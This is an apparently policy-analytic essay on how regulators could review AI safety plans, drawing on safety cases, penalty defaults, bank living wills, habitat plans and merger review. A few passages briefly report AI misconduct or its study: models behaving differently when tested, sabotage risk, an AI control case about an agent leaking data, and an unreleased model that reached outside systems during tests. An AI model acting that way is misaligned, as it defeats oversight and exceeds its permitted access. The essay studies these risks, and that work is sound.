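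In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that even diligent people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A reviewer who reads a long, fluent argument for safety may develop the same bias. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show how the system could cause harm, then change the design to prevent it.

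Defenders of safety cases reply that Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but make them shorter and have them written by people who knew the aircraft. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that writers would start from the danger. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists, have developed a method that requires writers to list the reasons their argument might be wrong and answer each one. An engineer who believes a system is safe has the same bias whether or not he writes his argument down, but if he does, others can at least challenge it.

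The two sides partly agree, since a safety case that lists its own weak points comes close to what Leveson asks for. But she seems right that, by default, a developer under commercial pressure who is writing to get permission is unlikely to look hard for reasons to be refused. An authority could assign one team of reviewers to argue that the plan fails, and require the team's written objections before any approval. It should not expect a different kind of document to prevent careless reading, since the BP plans that officials approved before the Deepwater Horizon disaster were not safety cases.

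### What safety cases could do for AI

Buhl and colleagues see the main benefit of a safety case as making the developer spell out its reasoning. Companies can already list the tests they ran, but in a safety case they must also explain why the results mean that the system is safe enough. This makes missing steps easier to see and lets people trace the consequences when something changes. For example, if researchers discover that a safeguard no longer works, they can find every conclusion that relied on it.

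As with other safety plans, a regulator could approve safety cases in advance, keep them on file, or consult them only after an accident. Buhl and colleagues see some value even in the two weaker options. Officials who only collected safety cases could practise reviewing them before their decisions became legally binding, and after an accident a safety case could help show whether the developer had been negligent.

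Buhl and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of safety cases. Assessing one takes expert judgement, so decisions will be less consistent than under fixed rules, and some inadequate safety cases will pass. Parts of a safety case may be secret or too technical for outsiders to follow, which makes it hard to check the regulator's work. A regulator that never has to write its own rules may also come to depend on the industry for its knowledge. Buhl and colleagues still conclude that safety cases would be worthwhile for the highest-risk systems.

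A developer can argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards will prevent one, or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities. The first argument is the easiest to make, but developers are losing that option. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Buhl and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of models with much more dangerous abilities.

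### The safety cases that exist so far

Most published safety cases for AI are sketches. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Joshua Clymer and colleagues, several of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, imagine a developer that pays experts to get around its safeguards. The developer measures how much effort they need and uses a model to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and others, argues that an AI agent working inside a company could not leak data even if it tried, because other systems and people are watching it. Both are useful patterns for a plan, but they don't show that a real product is safe.

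In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its users or the company. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion, though not with every step of the reasoning. So a qualified outsider can assess such an argument and give a more useful answer than yes or no. But the report came out five months after the model did, long after a 30-day review before release would have ended.

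Government testers have also found faults that developers missed. In 2025 CAISI discovered that flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent could be combined into an attack that took control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within a day. That December, Britain's institute reported that it had got past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this was getting harder. Its experts needed about ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

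A remaining gap is the decision to train a model, which OpenAI addressed in September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A month earlier, the company had paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A safety case written only for release would come too late to prevent such an accident.

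The field is young. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the debate "nascent" and set out to rethink its foundations.

AI also lacks the agreed standard that offshore regulators have. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its company-wide plan, refers to general standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation should manage AI risks but sets no acceptable level of catastrophic risk. A legislature could borrow the offshore test, but applying it requires an estimate of how much a safeguard lowers the chance of disaster, and nobody can currently tell a reduction of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 10 million. With the earlier invented loss of $500 billion, the larger reduction would be worth $50 million, and Corvane would clearly have to adopt the safeguard if it cost $10 million. The smaller reduction would be worth $50,000, and Corvane could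 refuse.

### Why tests may misjudge a model

A test can make a model look weaker than it is. The testers may not know the best way to use it, and customers with more time and better software may later get better results. The model might also behave differently when it detects signs of a test, or a developer might train it to do so. A test can also overstate a model's ability, because a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the skill.

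Most tests also use a substitute for the task people fear. Answering exam questions about viruses, for example, is different from handling them in a laboratory, and no responsible tester would try the whole task.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a model has no failures in 300 independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. To support a claim of one failure in ten million uses by testing alone, Corvane would need about 30 million trials without a failure, and those trials would have to resemble real use. Developers therefore have to support their most important claims with argument as well as testing.

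### One claim and 30 days to check it

Suppose Corvane claims in its safety plan that its filter blocks at least 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. As evidence, it reports that the filter stopped 1,990 of 2,000 test requests and that outside experts spent 200 hours attacking the filter without finding a general way around it. The authority gives three reviewers 30 days to assess the plan.

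The reviewers first confirm that they have the same version of the filter Corvane tested, and they rerun the 2,000 requests. If the results match, Corvane reported its test honestly. The reviewers then write 600 requests of their own with help from government biologists. If 21 get through, the failure rate is 3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.3% to 5.3%. The claim is false for those requests, and the authority can reject it with a reason Corvane will understand.

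If only three get through, the measured rate is 0.5%, but the interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.5%, so the reviewers have neither confirmed nor disproved the 99%.

A careful reader could spot a bigger problem on the first day, without running any tests: even if Corvane blocks 99% of requests, far more than 1% of attackers could succeed, because they can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Corvane needs to make a further claim, perhaps that it closes an account after five suspicious requests, which would cut the chance to about 5%. The reviewers would then ask how easily the same person could open another account.

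| What the reviewers want to know | What they can establish in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Did Corvane report its test accurately? | Yes, by repeating it |
| Does the filter work on requests that Corvane did not write? | Roughly, from a few hundred new ones |
| Could a skilled attacker get around it in six months? | They can prove it by succeeding sooner, but two weeks of failed attacks are weak evidence that nobody could |
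| How much would the answers that get through help? | Only what experts think, since a realistic trial would take longer and might be dangerous |
| Will the filter still work after the next update? | No, this needs checks after approval |

Three people working for 30 days on this single claim put in about 60 working days between them. A plan with 40 such claims would need 2,400 working days, eight times the 300 assumed earlier for a whole review. The authority would have to check only a sample, as NOPSEMA does. Checking three claims would take 180 days and leave 120 for reading the rest of the plan.

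Sampling is more likely to expose a plan with many false claims than a plan with only one. If ten of the 40 claims were false, three picked at random would include at least one false claim 59% of the time. If only one were false, the chance would be 7.5%. Reviewers can improve on this by picking the claims that would do the most damage if wrong, provided that Corvane doesn't know in advance which ones they will choose.

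## How the consequence of rejection changes the plans firms submit

Reviewers who can check only a few of Corvane's claims depend on Corvane to write a good plan. Whether it does depends partly on what it expects to happen if the authority rejects the plan. If rejection would do it little harm, it has little reason to submit anything better than the cheapest plan that has some chance of approval.

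### Penalty defaults

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the phrase "penalty default" in a 1989 article on contracts. Most contracts leave gaps, and courts fill them with default terms. Ayres and Gertner argued that a court should sometimes choose a term that one side dislikes, instead of the term most people would have agreed to, because that side will then speak up and negotiate a different one.

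Their main example was an English case from 1854, *Hadley v. Baxendale*. A mill stood idle because a carrier delivered a replacement crankshaft late, and the miller sued for his lost profits. The court refused to award them because the carrier had not known that so much depended on the delivery. A miller with a lot to lose therefore has to tell the carrier, which can then take more care or charge more. If the court had ruled the other way, the miller could have kept quiet, paid the ordinary price and left the carrier with a risk it knew nothing about.

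*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen 2006) applies the idea to rules on pollution and wildlife. A regulatory penalty default is a harsh rule that a firm can escape by getting the regulator to accept an alternative. To do so, the firm has to reveal what it knows, and it may have to produce new information. Without the harsh rule, a polluter would usually have no reason to negotiate.

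California's Proposition 65 is his clearest case. Since 1986, businesses there have had to warn anyone they expose to listed toxic chemicals, unless they can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. Businesses struggle to know who needs a warning and whether a court will find it adequate. But they don't have to warn anyone if they keep exposure below a numerical limit set by the state, so companies helped the state set limits. California set nearly 300 limits, faster and more cheaply than ordinary regulation would have.

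For plan approval, the theory implies that a firm that knows more than the authority will offer a better plan only if the default is worse for the firm than that plan. Even then, the firm has no reason to volunteer evidence that would get its plan rejected. If Corvane discovers that its safeguards don't work and it can't fix them, a harsh default gives it a reason to hide the discovery. A penalty default should therefore draw out reassuring evidence more easily than alarming evidence, so the authority still needs its own tests and penalties for lying.

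### A worked example

Suppose Corvane can submit a weak plan, which would cost $10 million to carry out, or a strong one, which would cost $40 million. The authority rejects weak plans half the time and strong plans one time in ten. If it rejects Corvane's plan, Corvane bears the cost of the default, D million dollars, instead of the cost of the plan. All amounts are invented.

| | Weak plan | Strong plan |
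|---|---|---|
| Cost if the authority approves it | 10 | 40 |
| Chance of rejection | 50% | 10% |
| Expected cost | 5 + 0.5D | 36 + 0.1D |

The strong plan has the lower expected cost if 36 + 0.1D < 5 + 0.5D, or D > 77.5. If the default costs Corvane 60, the expected cost is 35 for the weak plan and 42 for the strong one, so Corvane submits the weak plan. If the default costs 100, the expected cost is 55 for the weak plan and 46 for the strong one, so Corvane submits the strong plan.

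If the authority is so short of staff that half of all reviews reach the deadline unfinished, and the law treats those plans as approved, both rejection rates halve, to 25% and 5%. The expected costs become 7.5 + 0.25D and 38 + 0.05D, so the firm submits the strong plan only if D exceeds 152.5. With a default of 100, the firm submitted a strong plan when the authority always finished its reviews, but now it submits a weak one. Deemed approval therefore lets some bad plans through and also leads firms to submit more of them.

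The example assumes that Corvane knows the rejection rates, cares only about its average cost, has two plans to choose from and gets one attempt. It ignores the cost of writing a plan and any harm an accident would do to Corvane's own business, which would favour the strong plan. It also assumes that a plan's quality doesn't affect whether the authority finishes reviewing it in time. If the authority ran out of time only on weak plans, perhaps because a rejection needs more careful reasons than an approval, the weak plan's rejection rate would fall to 25% while the strong plan's stayed at 10%. D would then have to exceed 190.

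The reviewers' skill matters as much as the default. If they rejected 30% of weak plans and 20% of strong ones, D would have to exceed 250. If they rejected both at the same rate, no default would be harsh enough, because a better plan would not improve Corvane's chance of approval.

The wait for a decision doesn't affect which plan Corvane submits if it costs the same for both. But if the strong plan took longer to review because it contained more evidence, and the delay cost Corvane an extra 10, the threshold would rise from 77.5 to 102.5. If instead the weak plan drew more questions and the delay cost an extra 10, the threshold would fall to 52.5. An authority can therefore encourage better plans by reviewing well-supported ones first.

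Allowing resubmission changes the example more. Suppose Corvane can answer a rejection with the strong plan, which the authority then approves. A rejection now costs Corvane 40 for the strong plan plus R, its losses under the default while it waits. The strong plan is the better first submission only if R exceeds 37.5. If the wait is free, Corvane should always submit the weak plan first, at an expected cost of 25 rather than 40. If the second review takes 90 days, the default has to cost Corvane more than about $420,000 a day to deter it from submitting the weak plan first.

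For a frontier developer, $420,000 a day is very little. If each day of delay costs $50 million, the figure invented earlier, a ban on release passes the threshold within the first day. Even if both plans cost ten times as much, the ban would pass it in about a week. A ban is therefore easily harsh enough to make a developer write a good plan, provided the developer believes the authority would impose it.

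### Living wills for banks

Large American banks have written plans under a stepped default for more than a decade. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress worried that the biggest banks could not go bankrupt without wrecking the economy or needing a public rescue. Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore requires each of them to write a resolution plan, or "living will", explaining how the bank could fail in an orderly way under the ordinary bankruptcy code. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review the plans.

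A bank does not need its plan approved to stay in business. The plan stands unless the two agencies jointly find that it is not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy.

| Stage | What the agencies can do |
|---|---|
| They jointly find a deficiency | Require a corrected plan, normally within 90 days |
| The bank does not correct it in time | Impose stricter capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, or restrict the bank's growth, activities or operations |
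| The bank has still not corrected it two years after that | Order the bank to sell assets or parts of its business |

The agencies have a choice at the second and third stages, because the law says only that they "may" act.

The FDIC and the Federal Reserve were slow to use these powers. The largest banks filed their first plans in 2012. In August 2014 the FDIC concluded that the latest plans of 11 banks were not credible. The Federal Reserve did not join that finding, so the formal consequences did not apply, but both agencies told the banks to improve.

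In April 2016 the agencies jointly rejected the plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo, and gave the banks until 1 October to correct the faults. Only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan deficient, and only the Federal Reserve found Morgan Stanley's deficient, so neither bank faced the formal consequences.

Four of the five banks corrected their plans. Wells Fargo did not, and in December 2016 the agencies barred it from setting up international banking entities or buying any non-bank subsidiary. They also warned that they would cap the size of its non-bank and broker-dealer business if it had not fixed the plan by the end of March 2017. Wells Fargo submitted another revision, and the agencies lifted the restrictions in April 2017.

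This is fairly good evidence that a credible default consequence can improve a plan. The agencies had criticised the banks' plans in 2014, yet found five of them deficient in the next round. After the formal rejection, four of them satisfied the agencies within months. Wells Fargo, the fifth, did so after the first restrictions took effect but before the harsher ones were due. The first restrictions probably did it little harm, since most of its business was domestic banking. The threat of harsher restrictions and the embarrassment of being the only bank restricted may have mattered more.

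The agencies found no joint deficiencies in the plans that the eight largest banks filed from 2017 to 2023, but they found less serious "shortcomings" in four of the plans filed in 2017, six in 2019, one in 2021 and four in 2023. The FDIC considered Citigroup's 2023 plan deficient, but the Federal Reserve again disagreed, so in June 2024 the agencies treated the fault as a shortcoming. The banks' next plans were due in July 2025, and the agencies aim to respond within 12 months, by July 2026.

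Better marks do not prove that the banks are safer, because the agencies had published detailed guidance and the banks knew better what to write. But the banks also simplified their legal structures, set aside money for subsidiaries that would need it in a crisis, and changed financial contracts so that trading partners could not all cancel at once. Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina, in *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"* (2018), estimated that living wills raised the affected banks' cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points a year. They read this as a sign that investors had become less confident of a government rescue, which is what Congress wanted. However, the same banks also faced new capital rules in those years, so the effects are difficult to separate.

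None of the eight banks has failed, so their plans remain untested in practice. The nearest case is discouraging, because when Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but instead arranged a government-supported sale to its rival UBS. An AI safety plan is easier to check because inspectors can see whether the developer follows it every day, whereas a living will applies only after the bank fails.

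### Habitat conservation plans

The Endangered Species Act has a much harsher default. It forbids anyone to "take" a protected animal, which includes harming it, and government rules count serious damage to the animal's habitat as harm. A landowner with a protected butterfly on the property may be unable to build there at all.

In the early 1980s the ban on harming endangered species stopped a housing development on San Bruno Mountain, near San Francisco, where endangered butterflies lived. The developers offered to build on less of the land, keep most of the rest as a reserve, and pay permanently for replanting and for removing invasive plants. The butterflies would lose about 13% of their habitat, but the rest would improve. The ban did not require anyone to look after the habitat. The Fish and Wildlife Service liked the offer but had no legal power to accept it. In 1982 Congress let the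 service permit some harm to a species if the landowner had an approved and properly funded habitat conservation plan.

*Adaptive Ecosystem Management and Regulatory Penalty Defaults* (Karkkainen, 2003) reports that hardly anyone applied, and the service approved only 14 plans in the first ten years. The ban was severe, but the service had too few staff and too little political support to enforce it on private land, so a landowner who quietly cleared a field would probably go unpunished. A plan was also expensive, and the service could refuse a permit even if the landowner had met the basic requirements. In the worked example's terms, D was huge, but a landowner who did not apply was very unlikely to bear it.

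Bruce Babbitt, who became interior secretary in 1993, changed this. California had a voluntary scheme to protect the coastal scrub where the gnatcatcher, a small songbird, lives, but it was making little progress. Babbitt put the bird on the protected list, which threatened building projects on very valuable land across San Diego, Orange and Riverside counties. Landowners, local governments and conservationists then began to negotiate seriously, and they agreed on reserves covering thousands of acres and limits to building nearby. The legal basis for those agreements was a special rule for the gnatcatcher that worked much like the ordinary permits.

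Babbitt's department also stepped up enforcement of the ban, and by September 2001 landowners and officials had negotiated about 360 habitat plans covering 30 million acres.

The ban had not changed, so the increase suggests that enforcement matters more than how severe the statute's default is. But the government had also made the plans more attractive with a "no surprises" guarantee, under which a landowner with an approved plan would not have to pay for extra protection if scientists later found that the species needed it. Some landowners may have filed plans to get the guarantee rather than because they feared the ban. An AI authority that offered Corvane such a guarantee would probably get more cooperation, but it would be promising not to act on new evidence about a technology that changes every few months.

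More plans do not necessarily mean better protection either, because the law allows a plan to leave a species slightly worse off, provided its chances of survival and recovery do not fall appreciably. Karkkainen would prefer to require each plan to leave the species better off than the ban would. The equivalent for AI would be to approve a plan only if it protects the public at least as well as the default rule. That would stop a developer from using its plan to negotiate weaker protection than the rule provides, but comparing the two would require better measures of risk than now exist.

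A harsh default can also backfire before anyone files a plan. Some landowners have a reason to destroy habitat before a protected animal moves in, so that the ban won't apply to their land. Corvane could similarly release a model the week before the law takes effect, or persuade so many hospitals to rely on it that officials would not dare to switch it off.

The default may soon become milder, because in April 2025 the federal wildlife agencies proposed to rescind the rule that counts habitat damage as harm. Without that rule, many landowners would have little reason to file a plan.

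### What can go wrong with a penalty default

A default can be too harsh for the authority to use. Firms may then ignore it, or count on politicians and judges to protect them from it. Karkkainen notes that even Babbitt had to apply the Endangered Species Act cautiously because Congress might have weakened or repealed it. Under President Clinton, the EPA issued a demanding rule on how states must limit water pollution, but suspended it after opposition in Congress.

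The worked example can show how much this matters. Suppose the authority carries out only a share e of the rejections it should make, and approves the other plans because it fears the consequences. If Corvane can resubmit, the strong plan is the better first choice when

R > 75/e − 37.5.

If the authority always follows through, e is 1 and R has to exceed 37.5, as before. If it follows through one time in ten, R has to exceed 712.5. A harsher default can make up for some reluctance to follow through. But if the authority is reluctant because the default is harsh, doubling the penalty might more than halve e, and Corvane's plans would get worse.

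Harsh defaults also hurt good developers whose plans are rejected by mistake. In the version without resubmission, a default of 1,000 is far above the threshold of 77.5, so Corvane submits the strong plan. It still faces a one-in-ten chance of rejection, so its expected loss from rejection is 100, more than the 40 it would spend on the plan's measures. Some firms might reasonably leave the market or move abroad.

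If the default is too mild, on the other hand, firms may prefer it to writing a good plan. If the government's rule protects people well enough, it doesn't matter much that Corvane chose it over a plan of its own. Karkkainen suggests as a rule of thumb that firms should usually be able to afford the default and technically manage it, since negotiations will sometimes fail and the default will then apply. He admits that this conflicts with making the default unpleasant enough to avoid. Uncertainty about what the default will require can be enough to encourage planning. Under the Clean Air Act, most states wrote their own plans rather than accept a federal plan and let Washington choose the measures.

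An authority may also avoid rejecting plans. The bank regulators could do so by disagreeing with each other, because a deficiency had consequences only if they found it jointly. A legislature could give the decision to one body. It could also choose a default that takes effect if the authority doesn't act and that the authority wants to avoid, as Congress did for hazardous waste in 1984. EPA had failed for years to write standards for treating waste before disposal. Congress set a series of dates for different categories of waste, after which putting untreated waste in landfills would be illegal unless EPA had issued a standard for that category. According to Karkkainen, EPA met every deadline. The waste industry also had a strong reason to give EPA the information it needed.

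Deemed approval doesn't put this kind of pressure on officials. Karkkainen points out that an agency may not mind automatic permits, since they save it work. But a default that hurts only the applicant doesn't guarantee a decision on time either, as EPA's late reviews of new chemicals show. The difference may be that a late chemical review hurts one manufacturer, while a missed waste deadline would have disrupted industries across the country on a known date. The single decision date in *Rolling Thresholds* might put similar pressure on officials, because a late authority would hold up the whole industry and have to explain itself to Congress.

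The same power that makes a firm negotiate lets officials demand too much. In contract law a neutral judge applies the default, but a regulator both applies it and bargains over the alternative. Some landowners complained that this looked like extortion. Karkkainen proposes two limits that a court could enforce, adapted from Supreme Court cases about building permits. The regulator's demands must be reasonably related to the law's purpose, and the burden on the firm must not be grossly out of proportion to the public benefit. Under these limits, an AI authority could insist on better protection against theft of model weights, but it could not make approval depend on how a chatbot discusses the president.

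Litigation weakens any default that a court can suspend. If Corvane expects judges to suspend the default in 60% of cases, e is at most 0.4, and R has to exceed 150 instead of 37.5. The legislature could keep a moderate restriction in force during an appeal and require the court to decide quickly. Keeping a complete ban in force would be harder to justify, because a developer that won its case a year later might already have lost its customers.

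Finally, a penalty default can lead firms to make good promises that they don't keep. US federal agencies must write a long environmental impact statement for any project that would significantly affect the environment. Many avoid this by adding measures meant to make the damage insignificant. Karkkainen thinks this often helps the environment, but usually nobody checks whether the measures work, and courts have disagreed about whether the agencies must carry them out. The default therefore has to remain available after approval. It did in the Chesapeake Bay, on the US east coast, where state and federal officials planned to clean up the water by 2010 to avoid formal pollution limits. They failed, and EPA imposed the limits that December.

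### Defaults for models already in use

Choosing a default is much harder when people already rely on the developer's models. Suppose Corvane's existing models earn it $20 million a day and its new model would add $5 million a day. The authority rejects Corvane's revised company-wide plan, and Corvane needs 90 days to get a better one approved. The table compares what Corvane would lose in that time. The third column uses the formula above to show how often the authority would have to follow through on a justified rejection to make the strong plan the better first choice.

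| Default on rejection | Corvane's loss over 90 days ($ million) | Follow-through needed | Effect on existing users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all its models | 2,250 | 3% | They lose the service |
| Ban on the new model only | 450 | 15% | None |
| Government-written rule for all models, costing $3 million a day | 270 | 24% | Some functions or customers restricted |
| Last approved plan, if it covers the new model | About 0 | Impossible | None |
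| Last approved plan, if it does not | 450 | 15% | None |
| Restrictions that tighten every 30 days, costing $1 million, then $6 million, then $10 million a day | 510 | 14% | Restrictions grow, but the service continues |

A complete ban may not be the most effective consequence, even though the authority would have to follow through only about one time in 30. The authority might not do even that. A hospital that uses Corvane's model to read scans can't replace it immediately, and Corvane would know that the hospital's complaints would reach politicians before its own did. Similarly, before Babbitt, the Endangered Species Act had a severe ban that few landowners expected to face.

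Banning only the new model is much easier to carry out, since nobody depends on that model yet. But it does nothing about the older models if they share the fault that led to the rejection.

Corvane loses almost nothing by falling back on its last approved plan if that plan covers the new model, but loses as much as it would from a ban on the new model if the plan doesn't cover it. A legislature that chose this default would therefore need to specify that approval does not extend to substantially more capable models.

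A government-written rule can reduce the risk from existing models without taking them away, but in the example the authority would have to follow through on about a quarter of justified rejections.

Restrictions that tighten in steps seem to work best for models already in use. The authority can start with a restriction it is willing to impose, and customers get time to find another supplier. Wells Fargo's later history suggests that a regulator can keep such a restriction in place for years. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until it improved its management and controls. The cap was a penalty for mistreating customers and was unrelated to the bank's living will. It lasted until June 2025, and customers could still use their accounts the whole time.

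A firm with a strong plan in reserve can avoid the later steps, so it may not bear the full 90-day total. If Corvane can get such a plan approved within 30 days of a rejection, it bears only the first step, at a total cost of $30 million. That is below the $37.5 million threshold, so Corvane does better by trying the weak plan first. The authority could fix this by making the first step more expensive or by keeping it in force for at least 60 days after a rejection.

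The authority could sensibly stop the new model until it approves a plan that covers it, and keep the existing models running under the last approved plan with restrictions that tighten on published dates. Withdrawing a model that people rely on would need a separate finding that it is dangerous, like the one required for an emergency order. Corvane would lose at least $5 million a day from the first day, more than ten times the $420,000 needed in the example. The authority would not have to close a hospital's system to make the threat believable.

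## How approval works for firms that operate in many countries

So far Corvane has had only one authority to satisfy. In practice it would offer the same model in dozens of countries, and each could require its own kind of plan, set its own review deadline and choose its own defaults. Someone abroad could also use the model to carry out a cyberattack on a country that bans it.

### Three countries and one model

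In a hypothetical example with three countries, Arland reviews safety plans within 30 days and treats a plan as approved if it hasn't responded by then. Belmark takes 90 days and bans release until its authority approves the plan. Celand has no review but can restrict a model after release. Corvane, an AI developer, submits its plan to Arland and Belmark on 1 March 2028.

| What happens | Arland | Belmark | Celand | Earliest common date |
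|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arland never decides, and Belmark approves on its last day | 31 March | 30 May | 1 March | 30 May |
| Belmark also stops the clock for 25 days | 31 March | 24 June | 1 March | 24 June |
| Belmark takes four weeks to declare the plan complete | 31 March | 27 June | 1 March | 27 June |
| Belmark approves on 30 May but demands a change to the model, which Arland must then review | 29 June for the changed model | 30 May | 30 May for the changed model | 29 June |
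| Belmark rejects the plan or misses its deadline | 31 March | None | 1 March | None |

The common date depends on when the slowest country approves the plan, so Arland's short deadline doesn't affect that date unless a late change means Arland has to review the plan again.

Corvane could instead release the model in each country as soon as the law allows. Suppose the model would earn $5 million a day: $2 million in Celand, $1 million in Arland and $2 million in Belmark. Waiting until 30 May to release it everywhere would cost Corvane $450 million in lost earnings, compared with $210 million for a staged release, so it has a strong reason to start in Celand. Belmark's officials would get three months of evidence about how people use the model, but Belmark would also face any attack launched from Celand during that time, without the model's benefits.

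More authorities also mean more mistaken rejections. If five authorities each reject one good plan in ten, and their mistakes are independent, a good plan has a 41% chance of being rejected by at least one of them.

If neither Arland nor Belmark decides in time, Corvane can obey their conflicting defaults by serving users in Arland and blocking those in Belmark, though some users will get around the block by disguising their location. Corvane can also run a separate service for each country to meet different rules on customer checks or record-keeping, but it can't easily train a different model for each one. If it publishes the weights, people in Belmark can download them, so Arland's failure to decide in effect overrides Belmark's ban.

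### Merger control

Merging companies have dealt with the need for approval from several governments for decades. A large merger may need clearance in a dozen or more countries, and the companies usually can't complete it until they have every required clearance.

The European Union's Merger Regulation (2004) forbids companies to complete a large merger before the European Commission clears it. The Commission has 25 working days for a first review, or 35 if the companies offer concessions or a member state asks to take over the case. If the Commission has serious doubts, it opens an investigation that lasts up to 90 working days. Late concessions can add 15 days, and extensions that the companies request or agree to can add another 20. The two stages can take 160 working days, more than seven months, and longer if the Commission suspends the deadline because a company has withheld information.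 If the Commission misses its deadline, the merger counts as approved.

The Commission still examines difficult mergers despite this deemed approval, but it does much of the review before the deadline starts running. Elliott, Gordley and Parshurampuria (2025) explain in *Merger Control 2025* that it does this to avoid running out of time. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), the preliminary talks may take a week or two in a simple case and many months in a complex one. Arland's 30-day review could become much longer in the same way.

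The regulation has a second default for when the Commission does not respond. If a member state has asked to take over a case, and the Commission neither answers nor prepares to act within 65 working days despite a reminder, the case goes to that state. Rules for AI safety plans could similarly send the decision to another authority when a regulator misses its deadline, instead of automatically approving or refusing the plan.

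The government's silence has a weaker effect under American merger law. Companies normally wait 30 days after filing, or longer if the government asks for more documents. They may then merge unless a court stops them, but the government can still sue later. The Federal Trade Commission let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued over the purchase in 2020, and lost the case in 2025. An AI statute could likewise let Corvane release its model if the government missed its review deadline, without treating the plan as approved, so officials could still act if they later found a fault.

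Authorities that review the same merger often discuss it with each other. They usually need the companies' permission to exchange confidential documents, and companies often sign a waiver because contradictory demands would hurt them. Corvane could sign one too, but its waiver couldn't cover a government's classified tests. It would also have to exclude details that could help an attacker, unless every authority could keep them safe.

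Regulators that share documents can still reach different decisions. In 2001 the US government was willing to let General Electric buy Honeywell if the companies sold a helicopter-engine business, but the European Commission prohibited the deal and it collapsed worldwide. In April 2023 Britain blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. The European Commission approved it less than three weeks later, on condition that Microsoft license its games to rival streaming services. Britain could decide separately because it no longer belongs to the arrangement under which the Commission reviews large mergers for the whole EU, according to the law firm Sidley. Britain approved a revised deal in October, after Microsoft gave up some streaming rights.

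An authority may also lack the power it claims. In September 2022, the Commission prohibited the gene-sequencing company Illumina from buying Grail, a maker of cancer tests. Two years later, the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had no power to review the deal, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025). Illumina had already spun off Grail in June 2024, under pressure from both American and European officials. If an AI developer won its case two years after a ban, its model might already be obsolete.

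Merger review is a better comparison for publishing a model's weights than for a model that Corvane runs on its own servers. A merger usually takes effect in every country at once, so one country's refusal can stop the whole deal. Corvane can offer a model on its servers in one country and withhold it in another, but once it publishes the weights, it can't keep them out of any country.

### Shared reviews of medicines

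Drug regulators can share work while each makes its own decision. In Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, companies submit a promising cancer drug to several countries at about the same time. The partners now include Australia, Canada, Switzerland, Singapore, Brazil, Israel and Britain. *Regulatory Pathways Supporting Expedited Drug Development and Approval in ICH Member Countries* reports that regulators exchange assessments under confidentiality agreements and use a common template. The FDA can coordinate their questions, but each partner carries out its own review.

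*Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025) compares these drugs with other cancer drugs. The table separates how much sooner companies applied after the FDA filing from how much the review itself changed.

| Regulator | Application arrived sooner by | Review took |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 395 days | 23 days longer |
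| Switzerland | 233 days | 120 days less |
| Canada | 165 days | 77 days less |
| Brazil | 90 days | 50 days longer |
| Israel | 75 days | 2 days longer |
| Singapore | 39 days | 94 days less |

In Australia, Brazil and Israel, all the time saved came from earlier applications. An AI developer could submit its plan everywhere on the same day without a shared scheme, so it might gain much less from one. But reviews also became two and a half to four months shorter in Canada, Singapore and Switzerland, which suggests that shared work can help. Part of the difference may come from the choice of drugs, since Project Orbis accepts only those that qualify for FDA priority review.

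The countries can still reach different decisions. According to the FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions*, Canada approved the first drug for a slightly different use than the United States and Australia did.

A second group, the Access Consortium, divides up the work. Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland assign most parts of an application to a single regulator, and the others check its assessment. Skerritt and his co-authors found that this shortened reviews by 102 days in Switzerland but only five in Canada. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the regulators judged the method too slow and only exchanged information instead. A shared AI review with a 30-day deadline could also be too slow unless the authorities had agreed beforehand how to divide the work.

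### What AI companies have done

AI companies already delay or restrict some products in certain places. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator asked for more information. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024 and brought it to the EU, Britain and Switzerland at the end of February 2025. In September 2024 Meta published versions of its Llama 3.2 model that could interpret images, but the licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU.

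None of these companies was waiting for a government to approve a safety plan. Privacy law was the main known obstacle for Bard, and Meta complained more generally that European regulation was unpredictable. The delays still show that a company will hold back a product from a market as large as the EU when the rules are unclear, and they suggest that waits of about three months are commercially tolerable for at least some products.

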